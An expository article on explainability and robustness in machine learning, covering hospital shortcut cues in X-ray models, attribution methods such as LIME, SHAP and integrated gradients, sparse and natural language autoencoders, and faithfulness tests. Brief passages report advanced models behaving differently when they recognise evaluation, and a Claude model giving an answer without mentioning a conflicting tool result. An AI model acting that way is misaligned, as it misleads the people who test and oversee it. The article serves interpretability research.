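# Meaningful Explanations and Robust Behaviour in Deployed AI: The Foundational Machine Learning Research

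## What explanation and robustness mean, and why they are studied together

Explainability and robustness are research areas in machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which computers derive rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Explainability researchers look for accounts of an AI system's behaviour that are true and that people can use. Robustness researchers try to build systems that keep working when conditions differ from those of their training. The subjects overlap because a system that bases its right answers on the wrong evidence can fail in new conditions, and a good explanation might reveal the problem before then.

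### From training to use

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output, such as a probability of pneumonia. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Training searches for parameter values that bring the outputs close to the known answers, or labels, for a collection of examples called the training data. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error on those examples. A model with enough parameters could memorise its examples, so developers hold back part of the data, called the test data, and measure performance on it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets research groups compare their systems.

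Deployment is the use of a system, after its development, on real cases with real consequences. A test score predicts performance in deployment only if the test data resemble the cases that come later. Shuffling a set of images and splitting it in two makes the halves resemble each other, but images from elsewhere may differ from both. A distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. For example, the mix of patients may change, or the link between a visible sign and the disease may change. Cases from the changed conditions are called out-of-distribution.

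Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that a model can score well on new images from the hospitals it was trained on but much worse on images from elsewhere. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on held-back images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

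Even the 0.931 is less impressive than it looks. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking images by hospital alone scored 0.861. The trained model scored only 0.805 within the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 within the NIH images. A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the field of view.

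Zech and colleagues then tested whether uneven disease rates encouraged the model to use the hospital as a cue. They built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between Mount Sinai and NIH. With a rate of 5% at each, the model scored 0.739 on familiar sources and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on familiar sources and 0.641 in Indiana. The second model did better on familiar sources but appeared to do worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection held only 39 cases of pneumonia, and models trained at a single source did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that source. Still, the pattern across the engineered sets is hard to explain unless the models were using the hospital as a cue. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue like this, which predicts the right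 answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

### A classifier with two cues

A model small enough to work out by hand can show the same mechanism. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a classifier receives two facts about each X-ray: whether the lungs show an opacity (a pale patch where air should look dark) and whether the image carries a hospital marker. Half of the patients have pneumonia. Opacity agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of cases at every hospital, so it is present in 80% of patients with pneumonia and absent in 80% of the others. The marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of the training cases but in only 50% of cases at a new hospital, where it gives no information about the diagnosis. The two cues are independent given the diagnosis, so among patients with pneumonia, and also among those without it, knowing whether there is an opacity does not help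 predict whether there is a marker.

Probability theory then fixes the best rule for the training data. The odds of pneumonia start at one to one. An opacity multiplies them by 0.80/0.20 = 4, and a marker multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19; the absence of either cue divides the odds by the same number. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If each cue counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, then

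score = 1.386 × opacity + 2.944 × marker,

because ln 4 = 1.386 and ln 19 = 2.944. The rule diagnoses pneumonia whenever the score is above zero. Since 2.944 is larger than 1.386, the opacity can never overturn the marker. Among 1,000 training images the four possible combinations look like this:

| Opacity | Marker | Images | With pneumonia | Score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 385 | 380 | +4.33 | pneumonia |
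| absent | present | 115 | 95 | +1.56 | pneumonia |
| present | absent | 115 | 20 | −1.56 | no pneumonia |
| absent | absent | 385 | 5 | −4.33 | no pneumonia |

The rule is right for 950 of the 1,000, and it would do as well on test data from the same source. At the new hospital it is right only half the time. A rule that looked only at the opacity would be right in 80% of cases in both places, but it would score lower on any benchmark made from the original data. Training found the best possible rule for those data, which contained no sign that one of the cues would stop working.

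In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset, Colored MNIST, on the same plan. The task is to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. According to *Fishr* (2021), a later paper on learning under changed conditions, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule that uses only the digit's shape can reach 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in just 10% of the test set. A rule that follows colour is therefore right on 85% of the training images, if the two sets are equally large, and on 10% of the test images. This full reversal is more extreme than most hospitals would produce, but because the dataset is artificial, researchers know for certain which cue a model ought to use, which they rarely do with real data.

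### What robustness is

The word "robust" means little by itself, since a classifier may cope with blurred images but fail on images from a new scanner. Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, philosophers of machine learning, define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. They also specify a domain, meaning the range of changes to the modifier that count, and a tolerance, meaning how far the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols, d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in the domain, where T is the original target, Tₘ is the target after setting the modifier to m, d measures the distance between them and α is the tolerance.

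In this example, the target is accuracy, the modifier is the hospital, the domain contains the original hospital and the new one, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The two-cue rule's accuracy falls 45 points, from 95% to 50%, so it is not robust. The opacity rule is robust over this domain because its accuracy does not change, but it would fail if the domain also included a third hospital with an old scanner on which opacity agrees with the diagnosis in only 60% of cases. Robustness is a stricter demand than good average performance, because a rule fails if its accuracy falls too far at any one hospital in the domain, however few patients go there.

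By this definition, even a coin toss is perfectly robust, because its accuracy is 50% under all conditions. Freiesleben and Grote therefore require decent performance under the original conditions before asking whether a system is robust. They also allow targets other than accuracy, including explanations. An explanation is of doubtful value if it changes completely after an invisible change to the image, or if it stays the same when the model is replaced with a different one.

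### What an explanation is

The two-cue rule needs no separate explanation because it is an interpretable model, one built so that people can follow its decision rule directly. Anyone who compares 2.944 with 1.386 can see that the marker determines the output. The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 parameters, and nobody can read a decision rule from them. For such models, researchers use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A common kind is feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap.

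Researchers disagree about whether people must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) cite several works that assume this trade-off, but also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in many cases there is none. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible. They concede that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models, including large language models, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

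A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation correctly represents how the model behaves or computes. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs for the two-cue classifier would seem sensible to a radiologist, but it would be false. Even a faithful explanation may not be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual explanation, which describes a minimal change to the input that would reverse the decision. It can match the model exactly and still be worthless to a person if the change is to be ten years younger. A heatmap can also correctly mark a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, without helping them decide what to do next.

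Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases, though perhaps not for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. A fully meaningful explanation is one that its intended recipient can understand and use for a stated purpose. The fact that the marker carries about twice the weight of the opacity is meaningful to an engineer who can retrain the classifier, but it is of very little use to the patient.

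### Where the two subjects join

The NIST report organises these ideas into four principles for AI systems that are meant to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand what it supplies.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
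- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality. The next two principles do, and they can conflict. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning that tells people to take action, which everyone understands but which leaves out why the forecasters issued it. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. At the new hospital, the two-cue classifier is wrong half the time, yet saying that it relied on the marker would accurately explain every one of its mistakes.

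The knowledge limits principle differs from the others because it concerns whether the system should answer at all. Phillips and colleagues observe that the other principles implicitly assume the system is operating within the scope of its design. In their example of a bird species classifier, a user may go outside that scope by submitting a picture of an apple, or a picture of a bird so blurred that the classifier's confidence drops below a threshold. In both cases the system should decline to answer and explain why. The principle therefore brings robustness into a standard for explanations, because it requires the system to recognise conditions in which its performance no longer holds. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on how to evaluate that ability, and they left it out of their review of evaluation methods.

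The X-ray example suggests why declaring a limit is difficult. Unlike the apple, an image from the new hospital resembles the others, with lungs and perhaps a marker. The classifier's confidence doesn't drop either. When both cues are present, its score of 4.33 corresponds to a 98.7% probability of pneumonia, but only 80% of such patients at the new hospital have the disease. When there is a marker and no opacity, the classifier gives a probability of 83%, but the true share is 20%. Neither of the checks in the bird example would catch these errors. To declare the limit, someone would need to know both that the classifier relies on the marker, which is a question of explanation, and that the marker is no longer linked to the disease, which is a question of distribution shift.

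Both are hard to achieve with a real network. Zech and colleagues used heatmaps, which did highlight the metal token. But when they divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would probably not have removed the cue. They also found that a network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was archived with its colours inverted. Nobody had listed this as a possible change, and they discovered it only afterwards, when they went through images by hand.

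The gap between performance in tests and in use persists in newer and far more capable systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, automated testing in controlled conditions often overestimates how useful systems are in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a further problem, which X-ray classifiers do not have: some of the most advanced systems can recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently when they do, so the test itself can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Moshkovitz and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as an explanation, and no clear empirical evidence that explanation methods are improving.

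To predict whether an explanation or a robustness method will work for the two-cue classifier in a given real setting, someone would need to know three things: the weights, how often each cue agrees with the diagnosis at the new hospital, and what the person who receives the explanation can do in response. Researchers have not settled what someone would need to know for a network with seven million parameters, or for a language model with vastly more.

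## What the main explanation methods compute

Explanation methods can compute different things about the same trained model. Some estimate how the output depends on each part of the input, some look for a small change that would reverse a decision, and some describe the network's internal activity. Their results can differ even when the methods are used correctly, because every method leaves choices to its user. We can see the effect of those choices in the two-cue X-ray classifier because we know its rule, score = 1.386 × opacity + 2.944 × marker. The calculations below all use an image with both an opacity and a marker, for which the classifier gives a score of 4.33 and a pneumonia probability of 98.7%.

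### A simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME only needs to run the model and does not need access to its parameters. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It makes many copies of the input with random parts removed (in an image, greyed out) and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model that predicts these outputs from which parts remain, and the coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

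The procedure looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the input the copy kept. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the input grows, so close copies count most in the fit. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K parts in the explanation.

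g is only meant to approximate f near this input. The width σ determines how near, and it has no correct value. For example, a different classifier might diagnose pneumonia if either cue is present. For an image with both, removing one cue doesn't change the diagnosis, but removing both does. If LIME samples all four combinations equally often and D² is the number of cues removed, a width of 0.5 gives each cue a coefficient of 0.02, and a width of 2 gives each 0.44. A user would conclude from the first explanation that the cues hardly matter and from the second that they matter a lot, although both are reasonable descriptions of the classifier at different distances from the image.

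For the original two-cue classifier, the width makes no difference because a linear model fits all four combinations exactly. The scale of the output does matter. Ribeiro and colleagues fit the probability, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that one could fit the logit (the log-odds) instead. LIME gives the marker about five times the weight of the opacity on the probability scale and about twice the weight on the log-odds scale.

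Random sampling also adds some uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues users should not overlook. The method cannot capture some behaviours, whatever its settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no list of patches can express it.

A rough local explanation can still expose a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one message gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

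### Dividing the output among the features

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. In machine learning the members are features and the winnings are the model's output. The method adds the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. For feature i the formula is

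φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built a family of methods called SHAP on this formula. They showed that, among explanations that add up one effect per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The effects, plus a constant for the case where no feature is known, sum to the model's output. A missing feature gets zero. A feature's effect does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known. LIME also adds up effects, but its usual settings do not guarantee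 all three properties.

The uniqueness result holds only for a fixed v, so someone still has to decide how to calculate the model's expected output when a feature is unknown. If the user treats the cues as independent, an unknown cue contributes zero on average, because each cue appears in half the training images. Each known cue adds its own weight, regardless of the order in which the cues are revealed. The opacity gets 1.386 and the marker gets 2.944, or 68% of the total.

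Now suppose the user keeps the correlation found in the training data, where 77% of images with an opacity also have a marker. The average value of the marker, given an opacity, is then 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. Learning about the opacity first raises the expected score from zero to 1.386 + 0.54 × 2.944 = 2.976. Learning about it after the marker raises the score from 3.693 to 4.331, a gain of 0.638. The average of the two gains is 1.807. The same calculation gives the marker 2.524 (with unrounded weights), so its share is 58%. Only the reference distribution, meaning the probabilities used to fill in what is unknown, has changed, while the model is the same.

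Moving from log-odds to probabilities changes the shares again:

| Output explained | Unknown cues | Opacity | Marker | Marker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds score | independent | 1.386 | 2.944 | 68% |
| Log-odds score | correlated as in training | 1.807 | 2.524 | 58% |
| Probability | independent | 0.080 | 0.407 | 83% |
| Probability | correlated as in training | 0.169 | 0.319 | 65% |

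Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the correlation between cues kept, but offer independence as an assumption that makes the values easier to compute. If the cues are treated as independent, the attribution describes how the rule responds when someone changes one cue and leaves the other alone. Keeping the correlation also gives a cue credit for the information it carries about the other. For example, the safer classifier uses only the opacity, but with the correlation kept, the marker would still get 0.374 of the classifier's score of 1.386, or 27%. This would mislead an engineer looking for shortcuts. Assuming independence avoids that error, but it means running the model on combinations of features that may never occur together, and a complicated network's output on such inputs can be strange.

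The values are also hard to compute exactly. With M features there are 2ᴹ sets to consider, so when M is large the software estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

### Following the gradient

Neural networks allow an approach that needs less computation, because software can compute a network's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. But the gradient at a single point can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so an explanation based on it would attribute none of the output to x, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

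Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from there to the real input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

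The baseline for the X-ray here is an image with neither cue, which has a 1.3% probability of pneumonia. Integrated gradients attributes 31.2 of the 97.4 percentage point increase to the opacity and 66.2, or 68%, to the marker. Shapley values for the same baseline and probabilities are 16.1 for the opacity and 81.3, or 83%, for the marker. The results differ because integrated gradients follows a straight line through inputs in which both cues are partly present, while the Shapley calculation switches each cue fully on or off. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge a similar difference for the function min(x₁, x₂) and call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

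The baseline can matter even more than the route. If the baseline contains the same marker as the input, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the marker gets no credit, however heavily the classifier relies on it. For the same reason, a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels in the image.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line with a proof that it is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Their paper gives four new sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. These proofs show which conditions lead to integrated gradients, but a user still has to decide whether those conditions suit the question.

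### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives no scores. It takes the input and a desired output y, and searches for a nearby input x′ that would produce it. A common version minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′),

where d measures the size of the change and λ is large enough to make the search reach the desired output. For the X-ray, removing the opacity leaves a score of +1.56, so the diagnosis stands. Removing the marker leaves −1.56 and reverses it. The explanation is therefore that the classifier would not have diagnosed pneumonia if the marker had been missing.

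Anyone can check this claim by running the classifier on the altered image. But a classifier that used only the marker would yield the same counterfactual, so the explanation cannot show whether the opacity plays any part. The claim also describes only the classifier's behaviour, since removing the marker would not change the patient's lungs.

The designer's main choices are the distance d and which changes the search may make. The search should exclude changes that the person could not carry out. In the X-ray case, a search that could not change the marker would find nothing. For a network that takes raw pixels as input, the nearest solution is often many tiny, scattered changes that nobody can see. These reveal a weakness in the network but explain little to a radiologist, so designers usually also require x′ to look like a real image.

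### When explanations disagree

People who use these tools at work see such differences regularly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement. By disagreement they meant that the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature pushed the output up or down. They did not count differences in the numbers themselves, since 24 of the 25 considered numbers from different methods incomparable. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy supported the denial in one explanation and weighed against it in another.

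Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. By these measures the results for the X-ray agree perfectly, since the marker always comes first and both effects are positive. Agreement was much lower for real models. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP, both working on large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and another gradient method, both working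 on single pixels, was 0.001.

About two dozen practitioners and researchers then looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

When two explanation methods disagree, it does not necessarily mean that either is wrong, because they may correctly measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more, by an adjustable amount. Greater agreement could spare people some confusion, but it would not show that the explanations are true, because methods that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong.

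### A limit on what attributions can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for some questions, many attribution methods are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. Their main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

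Suppose a user wants to know whether a model responds to small changes in a certain feature, and decides by looking at the attribution. Specificity is the probability of correctly concluding that there is no response, and sensitivity the probability of correctly concluding that there is one, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss that ignores the model already reaches this bound exactly, with 0.5 for each. The same bound applies if the user wants to know whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output.

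When an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour of the model. In a model f with one feature, completeness makes the feature's attribution at x equal to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Suppose f is flat around x with a value of 0.9, so that small changes to x have no effect. If the baseline average is also 0.9, the attribution is zero. If f dips far away from x and lowers the average to 0.4, the attribution is 0.5, even though the behaviour near x is the same. The attribution can also be zero when f is steep around x, if the values of f elsewhere bring the baseline average to f(x). Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

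The proof relies on two assumptions to make these adjustments. First, the feature must vary continuously around x, or at least take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks of moderate size are. The two-cue classifier satisfies neither assumption, since each cue has two values and the score is linear. For linear models, most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly.

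The theorem concerns worst cases, so it does not show that SHAP usually fails on networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, and the results might be better for larger regions.

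The theorem does not apply to gradients when the question concerns sufficiently small changes, because gradients depend only on the model's behaviour at x. It also does not apply to the direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this approach can be made as reliable as one likes if the output cannot change too abruptly, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a real response more than 90% of the time without ever reporting a false one. The approach is practical for testing a suspected hospital marker, but much less so for someone who does not yet know which features to test.

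*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores can fail even for very simple functions when a group of features is correlated. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features together.

### Features inside the network

The methods so far relate a model's output to its input. Sparse autoencoders describe what lies in between. As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that later layers use. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the list h as a few active features out of a large dictionary. The encoder computes feature strengths a = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up one fixed direction per feature, scaled by its strength. Training minimises

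‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each activation. The result is a dictionary of unnamed features. A person or another language model then labels each feature, for example "Russian language", after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

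The loss measures how well the features rebuild the activations, not whether the model computes with them or whether the labels are right. The user chooses the layer, the training text, the dictionary size and the sparsity setting. The learned features also depend on the random numbers used to start training, which ideally would not matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these numbers. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The pattern held across three language models. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more consistent than those with TopK, even at the same level of sparsity. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete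 list of the features the model uses.

Later work makes the instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to each one they had found would reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the wording. Groups of unstable features still covered the same low-dimensional regions in every run, even though the individual features varied, so they were not just noise. A feature that reappears in several runs is therefore better evidence than one found in a single run. An unstable feature may still reflect something real, but its label should not be taken as the name of a distinct component.

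### Explanations in words

A user can ask a language model for the reasons behind an answer, or have it write out its reasoning before answering. The model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, without checking it against the computation that led to the answer, and the wording of the request can change the result. The explanation reads as a report of the model's reasons, but separate tests are needed to establish whether it is one.

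Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a case where a model's answer left out something important. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this.

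The researchers read the activations with a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses ordinary prose instead of a dictionary of features. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both models to minimise the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstruction. If the reconstructor can recover the activation, the description must carry information about it.

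The description might not carry that information in a form people can read, because the two models could develop a code that only they understand. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalise departures from readable text during the rest of training. The reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% by the end of training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduces these figures only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

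In at least one case, the method's descriptions helped researchers trace a model's behaviour to its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language well before the model used it, often before anything in the question suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found questions that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language.

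The known weakness is confabulation. The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading, such as quotations that do not appear in it, and further training did not make these rarer. Statements are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recur at several neighbouring words. A reader can check statements about the text against the text itself, but not a claim that the model suspects a trick or plans to deceive, which is what an auditor would most like to know. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could also infer things that the activation does not contain. The paper supports describing the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which need confirmation by other means. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), goes further and presents the method as turning Claude's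 thoughts into text. The method also requires about 500 words or word fragments of output per activation, so covering every step of a long conversation is impractical.

### Models that need no separate explanation

To build an interpretable model, the developer chooses a readable form, such as a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a points score, and then searches for the best rule of that form. A typical objective is

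average error + C × size of the rule,

where C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a shorter rule. The developer also chooses the features, which must mean something to the reader. A linear formula with thousands of terms is simple mathematically, but nobody can take it in.

Rudin argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions partly because a simpler post-hoc explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it usually can't tell where. If the explanation agreed with the original model in every case, it would be an equivalent model and the original would be unnecessary. Ribeiro and colleagues accept much of this, and claim only local faithfulness for LIME. Rudin also doubts that choosing a simple model means losing accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or number of previous arrests, many different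 models often perform about equally well, and a simple one is likely to be among them. Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, started from the observation that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since Rudin's argument is strongest for tabular data and deep networks have the clearest advantage on images and text.

In the X-ray example, if the developer allowed only one cue, the search would select the marker, which on its own is exactly as accurate as the two-cue rule. The simplest accurate rule is therefore to diagnose pneumonia whenever the marker is present. This rule would fail just as badly at the new hospital, but a radiologist could immediately see what was wrong with it.

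## How explanations are tested for accuracy

Anyone can check an explanation of the two-cue classifier against its weights, but a large network has no readable rule to compare an explanation with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They treat an explanation as a prediction of how the model will respond to some change, then make the change and see whether the model responds that way. But explanations rarely specify what they predict, and testers who make different assumptions about the prediction can reach opposite conclusions.

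### Three tests with three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three established tests. All three use a score s(x), such as the probability of the predicted class, to measure how strongly the model supports the output it gave for the input x.

Infidelity applies to attributions. The tester subtracts a change I from the input and checks how well the attribution φ predicts the drop in the score:

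infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]².

The product φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the size of its change and adds up the results. An attribution that exactly predicts every drop in the model's output has an infidelity of 0.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a rationale, which is a set R of features that the explanation picks out as important. A tester can turn an attribution into a rationale by taking its top k features. The formulas are

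sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

A lower sufficiency score is better because the chosen features should support the output by themselves, while a higher comprehensiveness score is better because removing those features should reduce support for the output.

SHAP gave two attributions of the log-odds score for an X-ray with both cues. Treating the cues as independent gave 1.386 to the opacity and 2.944 to the marker, while keeping their correlation gave 1.807 and 2.524. If a tester sets one cue at a time to zero, halfway between present and absent, the score drops by 1.386 for the opacity and 2.944 for the marker. The first attribution matches both drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The second is off by about 0.42 each time, so its infidelity is about 0.18.

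A test that uses only the top-ranked cue gives the same result for both attributions, because both rank the marker first. Setting the marker to zero lowers the probability from 98.7% to 80%, and keeping only the marker lowers it to 95%. Measured as drops in probability, comprehensiveness is therefore 0.187 and sufficiency is 0.037 for both attributions.

Each attribution does better in the test that shares its assumption, so setting cues to zero is not enough to show that the first attribution is more faithful. That test ignores what one cue suggests about the other, and so does the first attribution. A tester could instead replace the missing cue with its average value given the other cue, and compare each attribution directly with the drop. The drops are then 0.638 for the opacity and 1.354 for the marker. The order reverses, with a mean squared error of 1.54 for the first attribution and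 1.37 for the second.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of their three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, all present, and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time costs 12, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. They compare three attributions, using the top two features of each as its rationale:

| Attribution to features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
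|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

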